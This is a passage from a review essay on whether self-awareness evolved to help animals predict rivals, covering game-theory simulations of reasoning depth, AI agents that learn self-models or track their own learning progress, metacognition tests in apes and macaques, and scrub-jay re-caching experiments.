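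Having fewer links to learn can also improve prediction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a model with many adjustable parameters can fit existing data perfectly and still fail to predict new data. In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applied this reasoning to chimpanzees' mental models and argued that it reveals an adaptive advantage of mindreading. Suppose a monkey has made 72 observations, two for each of the 36 pairs of cue and behaviour. With only two observations of a pair, chance will often mislead it. But each cue appears in 12 observations, and so does each behaviour. If the cues are linked to the behaviours only through hunger, the monkey can use all 12 to judge how strongly that cue or behaviour is connected with hunger.

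Inferring a hidden variable such as hunger can also lead to wrong predictions. A sick monkey may have eaten nothing for two days but be too weak to fight. A rival that infers only that it is hungry will expect a fight, while one that has learned the direct link between sickness and fighting will not.

### Does the hidden variable have to be a mental state?

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that crediting chimpanzees with a theory of mind brings no economy. As Andrews (2016) explains their reasoning in *Snipping or Editing?*, a mindreader relies on the same observable cues as a behaviour-reader but does more work, because it has to learn the regularities in behaviour and then infer mental states as well.

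Andrews also objects that a behaviour-reader, too, could group different cues under one concept, provided it was a non-mental one. A chimpanzee stealing food might avoid both transparent tunnels and noisy trapdoors because either would lead a competitor to "detect" it. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, so the chimpanzee need not think of detection as mental. Similarly, a monkey might think of a rival as low on fuel, as we might think of a car. It would get by with 12 links without attributing any feeling to the rival.

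Whether representing another animal's hunger counts as mindreading depends partly on the definition. Boyle notes in *Mapping the minds of others* that it does count if mindreading means representing unobservable states that cause behaviour.

Whiten proposed testing for hidden variables by seeing whether an animal responds to a new cue in the ways it already responds to familiar ones. Suppose a monkey has learned how rivals behave when they have missed meals, and then meets a rival with hollow flanks. If it immediately expects all of that behaviour, it seems to have linked hollow flanks to hunger. Heyes objects that animals that only link cues directly to behaviour could pass too. The new cue might look like an old one. Or the monkey might have seen the two together before, so that one now brings the other to mind, as happens in experiments with rats.

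Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, quotes Whiten's claim that mindreading models are "more economical of representational resources". But she notes that the best candidates for mindreading are primates with large brains and corvids, the crow family. This suggests that a hidden variable, such as hunger, takes few resources to use but many to discover. Humphrey's introspectionist, which knows hunger from its own experience, would not have to discover the variable, but neither would an animal born with the concept.

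### Being right without being smart

The monkey example treated rivals' behaviour as fixed. But rivals also make predictions, and a trick that works while it is rare may stop working once everyone uses it. Evolutionary game theory models this by having strategies compete in a simulated or mathematical population, where the more successful ones become more common.

*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) describes an early model of this kind, published by the economist Dale Stahl in 1993. Stahl's players differed in how many steps of "I think that you think" they could take, and each chose the best response to players less smart than itself. He found that smarter players did not do better overall, and that less smart players did just as well when they chose the right action.

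If the best time to arrive at a crowded waterhole is dawn, a monkey that works this out by thinking about what the others will do gets no more water than one with an inborn habit of getting up early. If the thinking takes any extra time or energy, the monkey with the habit does better overall.

Stahl's players knew exactly how smart the others were, or at least how smart the less smart players were. Lenaerts and colleagues call this an extreme assumption. Real animals have to find out about their rivals, and modelling them may be useful in doing so.

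### Hide-and-seek

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, had their players learn about one another over many rounds. They compared five reasoning levels:

- Level 0 keeps track of how likely its opponent is to make each move. It is a behaviour-reader.
- Level 1 assumes that its opponent is at level 0 and tries to work out what that opponent has come to expect.
- Level 2 assumes that its opponent is at level 0 or 1, and has to find out which.
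- Levels 3 and 4 continue the pattern, always assuming that the opponent is less sophisticated than they are.

In hide-and-seek, one player hides in one of two places and the other guesses which. Whatever one wins, the other loses. If the hider has mostly used the left one, a seeker at level 0 will look there. A hider at level 1 expects this and hides in the right one.

The researchers simulated every pairing 500 times and compared the payoffs after 512 rounds. The more sophisticated player always earned more, and level 0 was almost always wrong about what level 1 would do next. But the advantage shrank as the gap between the players widened, so level 4 gained less against level 0 than level 1 did. A level 4 player has to consider four kinds of opponent and how each learns, using only the opponent's moves, which makes its predictions less accurate. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational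 cost, and it arises even if thinking uses no energy.

They then let the population evolve. Level 0 died out first, then levels 1, 2 and 3, until only level 4 was left. This happened from every starting mixture they tried. Level 4 was the highest level in the model, so the result is no reason to think that evolution would have stopped there.

The outcome was different in a coordination game called "battle of the sexes", in which the players do well only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Players failed to coordinate when both were at level 0 or both were at level 1. Level 1 players did best when their partner was more sophisticated, and going beyond level 2 brought no advantage. The population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2.

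Two level-2 players coordinated because they underestimated each other's sophistication by different amounts. One came to treat its partner as level 0 and the other as level 1, so they behaved like a mixed pair.

When the researchers combined the two games, levels 1 and 2 took over once cooperative encounters were common enough. Longer games required a smaller share of cooperative encounters for this to happen. Humphrey's early humans both competed and cooperated, so according to the model they should have read minds, but not very deeply. Devaine and colleagues compare this with an estimate by the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues, who inferred from how people play games that about 20% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. The match is only rough, because level 0 should have died out according to the model, and Camerer's levels describe how people choose a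 move, while the model's levels describe how players learn.

### Could a simpler player have won?

Devaine and colleagues also added two kinds of player that do not model other minds. One follows the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In hide-and-seek, this means choosing at random, so nobody can predict you, but you win only half the time. These players never survived in the long run. The other kind repeats whatever has brought rewards before, and it survived only when the games were very short. Simple habits may therefore be good enough if animals rarely have time to learn about a particular rival.

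People do use randomness to some extent. *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* reports experiments by Takahashi and colleagues in which people playing a competitive game made more random choices when they believed their opponent was human rather than a computer.

The behaviour-readers in these simulations were fairly simple. A player at level 0 responds to how often its opponent has made each move. A cleverer behaviour-reader could notice that after it has gone left often, its opponent tends to look left. It could then exploit a level 0 player without attributing beliefs to it. The simulations included no such player, so they show that modelling minds beats counting moves, but not that it beats every kind of behaviour-reading.

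The simulations don't include the energy or brain tissue that deeper reasoning requires. Devaine and colleagues think we don't need these demands to explain why people reason only a few levels deep, and that it is unclear how overall brain size relates to particular abilities. But in their purely competitive game, nothing stopped the most sophisticated players from spreading. If real animals live mainly by competition, we may need to consider energy use to explain why they don't reason more deeply.

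A later model by Qi and Vul pitted players with a theory of mind against players that always did the same thing and players that learned in other ways. Each player had to discover the other's hidden attitude towards it. According to Lenaerts and colleagues, Qi and Vul found that theory of mind came to dominate when the game environment was uncertain. This fits Stahl's result, because inborn habits work best when the right action stays the same.

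### The centipede game

Lenaerts and colleagues studied whether reasoning about others would evolve if players started with fixed and possibly false beliefs. They used the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a growing pot or leave it for the other. In the four-step version, the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles each time a player leaves it, and whoever takes it gets 80%.

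| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

Both players do better if the game goes on for a while. But at step 4, Player 2 gets more by taking (3.20) than by postponing (1.60). If Player 1 foresees this, it should take at step 3. By the same reasoning, Player 2 should take at step 2, and Player 1 should take at step 1. Perfectly rational players would therefore end the game immediately, with 0.50 between them. In most experiments with people, the game ends between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

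Each strategy in the model consists of two numbers, (*t*, *k*). The number *t* is the player's starting belief about the earliest step at which someone will take, from 1 to 5, where 5 means never. The number *k* is the player's reasoning level, from 0 to 4. A player at level 0 takes on its first turn at or after step *t*. A player at a higher level believes that its opponent has the same *t* but reasons one level lower.

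Take Alice, who is Player 1 and has the strategy (3, 2):

1. Alice believes that Bob is (3, 1), and that Bob believes she is (3, 0).
2. A (3, 0) player would take at step 3, so that is what Bob expects of her.
3. Bob would therefore plan to take at step 2, just before her.
4. So Alice takes at step 1.

Alice started out believing that people take at step 3, and she has concluded that she should take at once. In the model, she can also make mistakes. At each level of reasoning she may end up one step too early or too late, and she carries the mistake into the next level, so she will occasionally wait until later in the game.

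The researchers let all 25 strategies compete in a population of 500, where successful strategies tended to spread. They adjusted the strength of selection and the error rate until the simulated games ended at about the same steps as games between real people. The best-fitting error rate was about 0.19, or roughly one mistake in every five steps of reasoning. Because the researchers tuned the model to match human play, the match is not independent evidence for the model.

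Most players in the resulting population reasoned about others, but not very deeply. Level 2 was the most common, and levels above 3 were the rarest, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. In a six-step game that allowed levels up to 6, levels above 3 were rare or absent. Adding a penalty for each level changed the overall pattern of beliefs only when the penalty was very high.

Optimism evolved along with reasoning. Players tended to believe that others would take later than they did themselves. This is partly built into the model, because apart from mistakes, reasoning never makes a player take later. But the starting beliefs also became more optimistic than in populations where nobody could reason about others. When selection was strong, a new stable strategy, (5, 3), appeared. A player with this strategy starts by believing that nobody will ever take, reasons three levels from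 there and takes about halfway through the game.

Lenaerts and colleagues found that (5, 3) could beat (1, 0), which takes at the first opportunity without thinking about anyone else, only when mistakes were common enough. When the error rate was 0.06 or less, (1, 0) always won. Between 0.06 and 0.12, either could win depending on how common each was at the start, but (1, 0) had the better chance. Above 0.12, (5, 3) had the advantage.

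This challenges the claim that better prediction improves an animal's chances. The successful players had false beliefs about when others would take and how deeply others reasoned. They did well because their optimism and reasoning together led them to wait for the pot to grow.

### When the pot stays the same size

The results also depended on the details of the model. In the version that best matched human play, players moved one step earlier only if they stood to gain by it, and otherwise kept their previous conclusion. With two other reasoning rules, levels 0 and 1 matched human behaviour best, and strong selection led to a population entirely of (1, 0).

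Lenaerts and colleagues also tried a game in which the pot doesn't grow. Taking at the first step splits it equally, and taking later gives the taker an increasingly large share. The most common players in this game took as early as possible and did not reason about others. The researchers conclude that deeper reasoning evolved in the original game because larger rewards later on tempted players.

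A pot that never grows looks more like a single fruit that two monkeys both want, but players in that game can do well by following a simple rule, which is to take at once. In hide-and-seek, one player's gain is also the other's loss, but no such rule works because an opponent can exploit any regular habit, and the deepest reasoners won. Competition over something scarce favours reasoning about rivals when the best action depends on what those rivals are about to do, and not when a fixed habit works just as well, as in Stahl's model.

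### Self-awareness is missing from the models

All these models concern how well players reason about others. None compares players that are aware of their own minds with players that aren't.

The models assume that others are like oneself. Alice believes that Bob has the same starting belief as she does and reasons in the same way. She is always right about how he reasons, because every player in the population uses the same rule. Devaine and colleagues' players likewise assume that others learn as well as possible from what they see, which is true of everyone except the two kinds of player added later. A small monkey facing a large one can't count on being so similar. We therefore can't use these models to learn how often projecting onto others would mislead an animal, or whether projection would still evolve if it did.

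Alice doesn't need introspection either. She predicts Bob by running her own reasoning with one level fewer, without having to recognise her starting belief as her own. This is close to Gordon's claim that simulation doesn't require looking inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes a similar difficulty that Dennett and two other philosophers raised in 1978 about experiments on chimpanzees. If two animals are in the same mental state, one can predict the other by reasoning from its own state, without attributing that state to anyone.

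Some players need a sort of self-model. In hide-and-seek, a level-1 player has to work out what its opponent expects it to do, so it must represent itself as its opponent sees it. But this is a model of its behaviour. The player could know that it has often hidden on the left without knowing anything about its own wants or fears.

The models also leave out hunger. In the hide-and-seek and centipede games, the players know the payoffs, and a meal is never worth more to a player that has gone longer without food. To test whether Humphrey's introspectionist has an advantage, a model would need players whose hunger varied, only some of whom could use their own hunger to interpret their rivals' behaviour.

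### Too many rivals to learn about one by one

Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues (2017), in *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, include self-modelling in their account, but they argue for it in words and don't test it with a model. They begin with what an animal must work out to act in a social world: how to reach a goal and why it wants to, what objects it needs, where they are, when to act, and who else is involved. The "who" is especially hard because other animals' mental states are hidden and those animals are trying to solve the same problems in a world with limited resources.

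Arsiwalla and colleagues think that an animal that deals with only a few others could learn how each of them behaves. As the number of animals grows, this would eventually take more memory and processing than the animal has. One solution is for the animal to model others' intentions and its own. They propose that consciousness makes this modelling possible and is therefore a strategy for cooperating and competing in large groups.

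A crowd combines both kinds of scarcity, since it means more rivals for the food and more individuals to keep track of. But a large group doesn't necessarily make behaviour-reading harder. A monkey that learned 36 separate links for each of 50 companions would have 1,800 to remember. If the companions all behave in much the same way, though, it can learn the 36 links once and use them for everybody. A model based on the monkey's own mind won't help much if its companions all behave differently. Modelling others on oneself works best when animals respond to hunger and fear in similar ways but differ in how hungry or afraid they are at the moment. In that case the monkey could learn 12 links and keep track of how hungry each companion is.

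Ants live in far larger groups than monkeys, but Arsiwalla and colleagues rank social insects below humans for both social and computational complexity. They explain that insect colonies are resilient because no individual matters more than another. An ant therefore has little reason to track what any particular nestmate wants, even in a large colony.

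## Does a model of oneself make exploration more efficient?

The fifth step of the evolutionary argument includes the claim that better prediction saves an animal exploration. Exploring takes energy and exposes an animal to predators, so a monkey that finds fruit in the second tree it checks is better off than one that has to check ten. A self-model is a representation of one's own body, states or likely behaviour that one uses for prediction or control. It could save the monkey some searching in three ways:

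- It could separate changes that the monkey causes by moving from changes that something else causes, so that the monkey investigates only the latter.
- It could register what the monkey doesn't know, so that the monkey looks where it will learn most.
- It could help the monkey predict where its rivals will look.

### Telling your own movements from outside events

If a monkey turns its head 10 degrees to the right, its view of a distant tree shifts 10 degrees to the left. The monkey can ignore this shift because its own movement explains all of it. If one branch shifts by 13 degrees, 3 degrees remain unexplained, and there may be a snake. The brain can do this subtraction using an efference copy, which is a copy of the command it has just sent to the muscles.

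An animal may also have to learn which parts of the scene it controls. Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, describe a program that learns this while playing the Atari video games Pong and Breakout. The program receives the 128 bytes of the game's memory but has no information about which of them represents its own racket. It works like this:

1. It picks the 10% of the inputs that change most and treats each as a candidate for "self".
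2. For each candidate, it measures how much better it can predict the next value if it takes its own last action into account.
3. It keeps a candidate if knowing the action at least doubles the probability it gives to the right value, on average, and discards the rest.
4. One set of modules then picks the most desirable next state of the whole game. Another set votes for the action most likely to bring the "self" part to where it should be in that state.

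The program measures the improvement in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the threshold is 1 bit. Suppose a racket goes up, goes down or stays put equally often. If the program ignores its own action, it gives the right position a probability of 1/3. If the racket is its own and always moves as commanded, knowing the action raises this to 1, an improvement of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For the opponent's racket, the probability stays at 1/3, so the improvement is zero.

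Pivovarov and Shumsky report these scores after 50,000 training games, measured as points won minus points lost:

| Player | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.4 | −4 |
| MARTI-4, the previous version | −15.8 | no score |
| MARTI-5 | −11.5 | 50 |
| Average human | −3 | 31 |
| DQN, a neural network from 2015 | 20 | 168 |

They conclude that separating self from world gives "a significant selective advantage in predictive control". They suggest that this advantage drove the evolution of the brain's two visual pathways, one for identifying things and one for locating and acting on them.

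The game scores don't establish that a model of oneself makes exploration more efficient. By Pivovarov and Shumsky's own figures, MARTI-5 beats average human players only at Breakout, although they write that it does so at Pong too. More importantly, they never switched off the search for a self while keeping everything else the same. The nearest comparison is with MARTI-4, which couldn't separate itself from the world and scored 4.3 points lower at Pong, but other differences between the versions might explain some of that gap. DQN had no built-in mechanism for finding itself and did far better than MARTI-5 at both games. It trained differently and, as Pivovarov and Shumsky acknowledge, may have developed some implicit self-model, but a player evidently doesn't need an explicit one to do well. The study also doesn't simulate evolution, so even a proven benefit would show only that selection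 could have favoured the mechanism, if the benefit outweighed any disadvantages.

MARTI-5 also finds the wrong kind of self for Humphrey's purposes. It counts something as part of itself if it changes quickly and responds at once to the program's actions, as a racket or a hand does. Hunger builds up over hours, and its level a moment from now is easy to predict whatever the animal does, so the program would not count hunger as part of itself. Pivovarov and Shumsky say that telling self from world is necessary but not sufficient for self-awareness, which is a more modest claim than the evolutionary one.

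This kind of self-model might still be a first step towards understanding others. Lippi, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development*, propose that a machine could start by trying out its actions to see what they do. It would then notice effects outside its control, infer that other agents are at work, and eventually take their thinking into account. They compare this to learning an unfamiliar video game. But the proposal is a research agenda, and the last step is by far the hardest. The monkey may know that it didn't move a branch, but it can't infer from that alone whether the wind or a rival did, or what the rival wants.

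### Looking only when you don't know

A monkey can also save effort by searching only when it lacks information. The psychologists Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised a test of whether animals do this. An experimenter hides food in one of two tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The animal may choose only one tube, but it can bend down and look inside first. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children looked more often when they had not seen where the food went.

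This could be a simple routine in which an animal with no memory of the food's location searches until it sees food. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong?*, gives two reasons to doubt this. After looking into an empty tube, apes chose the other one without checking it on about 17–34% of trials, depending on the species. They also looked on about 35% of the trials in which they had just watched the food go in. Call compares this to checking for your passport before a flight even though you remember packing it.

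To test the comparison, Call gave the task to 26 gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. They checked more when the food was better and when more time had passed since they saw it hidden, and less when he angled the tubes to make looking harder.

A simple calculation would produce this pattern. If looking removes all doubt, an ape should look when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of choosing wrongly without looking, *v* is the value of the food and *c* is the effort of looking, measured in the same units as *v*. Suppose the food is worth 10 and the effort is 1. An ape that has to guess between two tubes has a 50% chance of being wrong, so it gains 5 on average by looking, which is well above the effort. An ape with only a 5% chance of being wrong gains 0.5, so it should choose without looking. But if the food is worth 40 instead, or if the chance of being wrong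 rises to 20% after a delay, either change alone raises the gain to 2, and the ape should look.

Wild monkeys show part of the same pattern. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) tested ten free-ranging monkeys with four tubes, one of which held food. The experimenter put her finger either into the baited tube alone, which made the food's location obvious, or into all four, which left it ambiguous. The monkeys looked on 44% of the obvious trials and 82% of the ambiguous ones. On ambiguous trials, they found the food 82% of the time if they looked and 25% if they didn't, the rate expected from guessing. They looked less when looking took more effort, but offering peanuts instead of sweet potato or carrot made no overall difference.

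### Is a signal of uncertainty enough?

Psychologists often describe this behaviour as metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own thinking. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, object that mental states can be "sensitive to salient forms of ignorance, but without representing ignorance". In their view, when a monkey can't recall where the food is, it becomes curious. The content of its curiosity is the question "where the food is", which concerns the tubes and doesn't refer to the monkey or what the monkey knows.

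The passport effect is harder to explain this way, because the apes looked even when they remembered the food's location well. Another theory, response competition, fits the results less well. It holds that an urge to grab the right tube competes with a weaker urge to search. Better food should then strengthen the urge to grab and reduce looking on trials where the animal saw the food go in, but Call's apes looked more when the food was better. However, in their review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) caution that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

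The calculation above suggests that an ape needs some estimate of *p* to check at the right times, such as a feeling of doubt that grows as a memory fades. By a broad definition that is metacognition, and the review reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking. But *p* could equally stand for a fact about the tube, how likely it is to be empty. The ape doesn't have to think "I might be wrong", and it certainly doesn't need a concept of itself as one ape among others.

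Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment to help test whether people rely on awareness of their own minds when they search for information. Participants would search while also judging how confident they felt about something else. If searching relies on this awareness, the two tasks should compete for the same resources, and participants should search less well than they would alongside an equally hard task without confidence judgements. Carruthers and Williams expect no difference.

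### An agent that looks for its own mistakes

Researchers can estimate how much an animal might gain from such a signal by comparing artificial agents built with and without one. In an early example, *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a room ten metres square, usually with one object. The agent could turn, move, and push or twist anything it could see within two metres. It had no goal and received no outside reward.

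The agent had two neural networks. The world-model learned how actions change the scene. In the version that worked best, it did this backwards, by looking at images from before and after an action and working out what the action had been. The self-model learned to predict how wrong the world-model would be. Together they ran in a loop:

1. The self-model takes the current view and a possible action, and predicts the world-model's errors over the next several time steps.
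2. It does this for various possible actions and adds up the predicted errors for each.
3. The agent picks an action at random, but with much better odds for actions that promise larger errors.
4. It acts, and both networks learn from the result.

At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world-model learned what the agent's movements look like. Once the world-model could predict these movements, the agent no longer expected large errors from them and turned to objects. It ended up handling the object in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.40% for an agent that had the same world-model but acted at random.

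The extra practice improved what the curious agent learned. On test scenes with an object within reach, it identified the force it had applied 51.1% of the time, against 42.1% for the random explorer. Its visual network was also more useful for telling 16 shapes apart, a task it had never trained on, with 28.5% correct against 12.3%. On simple movement, it did almost as well as the random explorer, judging its forward speed correctly 95.3% of the time against 96.0%.

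This shows that seeking out one's errors can work far better than acting at random, but not that the agent needed a self-model to do so. Haber and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that simply repeats whatever has surprised it before. The self-model also contains very little about the self. The network attaches a number to each action, which we could read as "I will get this wrong" or as "this is interesting".

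### Errors are not the same as progress

An agent that seeks out prediction errors can get stuck on things it will never learn to predict, which researchers call the white-noise problem. Haber and colleagues give the example of pressing an object straight down into the floor. The object stays still however hard the agent presses, so the world-model can't infer the force from the images and keeps making mistakes.

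One remedy is to seek learning progress, meaning a fall in errors over time. Imagine a young monkey that can spend its morning on one of three activities:

| Activity | Errors last week | Errors this week | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a familiar tree | 5% | 5% | none |
| Guessing which leaf the wind will move | 90% | 90% | none |
| Cracking nuts | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

An agent that seeks prediction errors will keep watching leaves move, even if it can't learn to predict them, so it does better to seek activities where its errors are shrinking, such as learning to crack nuts. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes systems that seek progress in this way. One part learns about the world, and a metacognitive part tracks how the errors change. The agent favours activities with high progress but sometimes tries others, in case they have become learnable.

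This takes more self-knowledge than seeking errors does, because the agent has to compare how good it is now with how good it used to be. It is also hard when there are thousands of things to learn. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *MAGELLAN* with a small language model that practised tasks in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The model could pick things up, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water, and only 0.1% involved carnivores.

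Gaven and colleagues' method, MAGELLAN, estimates the agent's chance of success at each goal and compares this with its earlier estimate. The agent then mostly practises the goals whose estimates have changed the most. Because the estimates depend on what the goal means, success at growing one plant also raises the estimate for similar plants. Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, from a separate record of successes for each goal, and from records for expert-defined groups of similar goals.

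After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached 90% success in every category. It could also estimate its chance of success at goals it had never tried. On a scale from 0 to 1, these estimates were off by 0.11 on average, while the goal-by-goal record was off by 0.53 because it put the chance of success at any new goal at zero. A list of one's own past results is little help in a new situation, as with predicting other people's choices.

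This is better evidence for self-models than MARTI-5 or the playing agent provides, because the competing agents learned in the same way and differed in how they chose what to practise. But an agent using goal groups made by experts learned even faster, because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could quickly discard. Good knowledge of the world can therefore replace some knowledge of oneself, and an animal born with a sense of what is worth trying might need less self-monitoring.

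MAGELLAN also learns how good the agent is without introspection. It uses a list of goals, successes and failures, and an observer with the same list could learn the same thing. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) argues that AI agents will need to judge their own progress as their abilities outgrow fixed tests, but that outside measurement will still have a role.

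### Would a solitary animal benefit?

None of these gains depends on having rivals. The playing agent was alone with its objects, and the agent in Little-Zoo had no competitors. Pong has an opponent, but MARTI-5 treats it as part of the outside world. Relative to human players, the program did better at Breakout, which has no opponent, than at Pong. A bear that lives alone could save effort by discounting its own movements and by knowing when it has forgotten where the berries are. If self-models first evolved for these purposes, animals may have had them before they needed to work out what others were thinking.

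Comparisons between species weakly support the same conclusion. Orangutans spend much of their lives alone, yet they check the tubes as other great apes do. Capuchin monkeys live in groups, but studies of their information-seeking conflict. Roberts, McMillan and colleagues (2012) report in *Information Seeking in Animals* that dogs, which are highly social, don't readily look before choosing, and neither do rats or pigeons. All three do prefer an informative option to an uninformative one when they have to choose, perhaps because they are drawn to signals that have been paired with food.

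If social competition had produced this ability, we might expect dogs and capuchins to do better than orangutans. But researchers have tested few species, and an animal may fail for other reasons. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins tend to try everything quickly, while macaques are more cautious. Such an impulsive animal might not stop to look even if it registered its own uncertainty. Orangutans could also have inherited the ability from ancestors they share with the more social apes.

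### Searching where others search

An animal can search less by using what its rivals have found. Suppose a monkey is looking for fruit that is in one of ten trees. If it checks them in random order, it will check 5.5 trees on average before it finds the fruit, counting the tree with the fruit. If it has watched a rival check six trees and find nothing, only four remain, and the average falls to 2.5. If it can tell that the rival knows where the fruit is, it can follow the rival and check just one. The monkey doesn't need a self-model to rule out the six trees, and it may not need one to recognize a knowledgeable rival, because the way the rival walks may be enough.

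Chimpanzees take account of what rivals know. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food behind barriers. The low-ranking animal was more likely to go for food when the dominant had not seen it hidden. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, also used a competitive game. Their chimpanzees distinguished informed rivals from uninformed ones but did not take account of false beliefs. Neither result shows that the chimpanzees drew on their own experience of seeing and knowing.

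Self-knowledge could help more when the rival has not moved yet. Suppose two hungry monkeys can see a tree with ten fruits and another with six, and must set off at the same moment. If both go to the fuller tree and share it equally, each gets five. A monkey that notices it wants to go to the fuller tree, and assumes its rival does too, can go to the other and get six. But if the rival reasons the same way, both go to the tree with six, get three each, and leave the other ten uneaten. Using itself as a model of its rivals therefore helps a monkey most when few of them do the same.

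## Do animals use their own experience to predict others?

A monkey may head for the tree with less fruit because it expects its rival to want the fuller one. It may be judging the rival by its own appetite, or it may have noticed over the years that rivals go for fuller trees. We can't tell which by watching ordinary competition, because an animal that lives among others of its kind has had many chances to learn what they do.

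Experimenters can separate the two explanations by giving two groups of animals different experiences and then showing both groups the same behaviour. Suppose some monkeys have stood behind a screen of leaves and found that they could see out, while others have stood behind a denser screen and found that they couldn't. The screens look alike from a few metres away. A rival then goes behind such a screen, and only the monkeys that could see out keep away from the fruit in front of it. Both groups saw the rival do the same thing, so the difference must come from their own experience behind the screens. This kind of experiment is the most direct test of the fourth step of the evolutionary argument, that awareness of one's own states supplies a model of others' states.

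### The behaviour-reading objection

The design grew out of an objection by the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Daniel Povinelli to most research on theory of mind in animals. The low-ranking chimpanzees that went for food when a dominant rival had not seen it hidden may have understood that the rival didn't know where the food was. But they could also have followed a rule about behaviour, for example that a rival takes food it was facing when someone put it down, without thinking about what the rival knew.

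In 1998 Heyes proposed a way round this problem that became known as the goggles test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. An animal first tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour, but it can see through only one pair. Later it meets another individual wearing one of the pairs. Neither the goggles nor the wearer's behaviour shows whether the wearer can see, so the animal can tell only by drawing on its own experience.

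### Jays that have been thieves

The best-known experiment on animals' use of their own experience involved western scrub jays, which hide surplus food and come back for it later. They also steal from each other. If another jay watched them hide food, they often return once it has gone and hide the food again, which researchers call re-caching.

In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that this habit depends on having stolen food. They had three groups of seven hand-raised jays, each with different experience from an earlier experiment. The first group had watched another jay hide its food and had then stolen it. The second had watched but never had the chance to steal. The third had stolen food after hearing, but not seeing, another jay hide it.

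Each jay now had 15 minutes to hide worms in a tray of sand. Either another jay was looking on from the next cage, or a towel blocked its view. Three hours later the jay got its tray back in private, together with a new one, and could eat the worms or hide them again. These are the shares of recovered worms that the jays re-cached:

| Earlier experience | After being watched | After caching in private |
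|---|---|---|
| Watching and stealing, tested in California | 44% | 6% |
| The same birds, tested again in Cambridge | 28% | 8% |
| Stealing only | 44% | 9% |
| Watching only | 10% | 6% |

The thieves put most of the re-cached worms in new places, where the onlooker had no reason to search. The birds that had watched and stolen also filled two trays one after the other, one in front of an onlooker and one in private. They later re-cached 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and only 4% of those from the private tray. They treated the two trays differently, so they evidently weren't just nervous after being watched.

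Emery and Clayton concluded that the jays related their own past as thieves to the risk that another bird would steal from them. But the groups were small, and the researchers tested each group separately without directly comparing thieves with non-thieves. A modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed in the jays that had only watched, because they re-cached so few worms.

Besides learning what it is like to steal, the thieves had learned that a bird can get at food in a tray that another bird filled. A jay that had never stolen might have understood that its neighbour wanted the worms but seen no danger, because the neighbour was in a different cage.

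### Could stress explain re-caching?

That last explanation comes from van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, who built a computer model of a jay that knows nothing about other minds. Behaviour-reading accounts often need a new rule for every new result, and they wanted to avoid this. Their virtual bird has one learned rule, to cache far from other birds, and otherwise responds to stress. It works like this:

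1. An onlooker makes the bird stressed, and stress makes it cache more. It starts moving worms around while the onlooker is still there.
2. It remembers every place where it put a worm, including places it has since emptied.
3. When it gets the tray back, it searches some of these empty places and finds nothing.
4. Each failure adds stress, so it re-caches more.

The virtual bird re-caches more after being watched, although it doesn't remember that anyone watched it. It also matched the results of a later experiment in which real jays re-cached more after a dominant bird had watched them than after a subordinate one. The researchers set the model's three adjustable numbers to match the real birds' performance, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. They also didn't simulate thieves and non-thieves, but they suggest that only thieves find a neighbour stressful, because only thieves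 have learned that trays can move between cages.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the model with eight jays. Each jay hid peanut halves in the same tray in two sessions, one with an onlooker and one without. Small marks on the peanuts showed which session they came from. The jays later moved more of the peanuts they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden unwatched. This result is hard to reconcile with the model, because a stressed bird should be equally likely to move any peanut in the tray.

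In another experiment, Thom and Clayton secretly removed every peanut a jay had hidden, about 14 on average, and then gave it 40 new ones. According to the model, this loss should have been very stressful and caused a burst of caching. But the jays hid no more peanuts than when they got back a tray that had never held any food. They put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray, which shows that they had noticed the theft.

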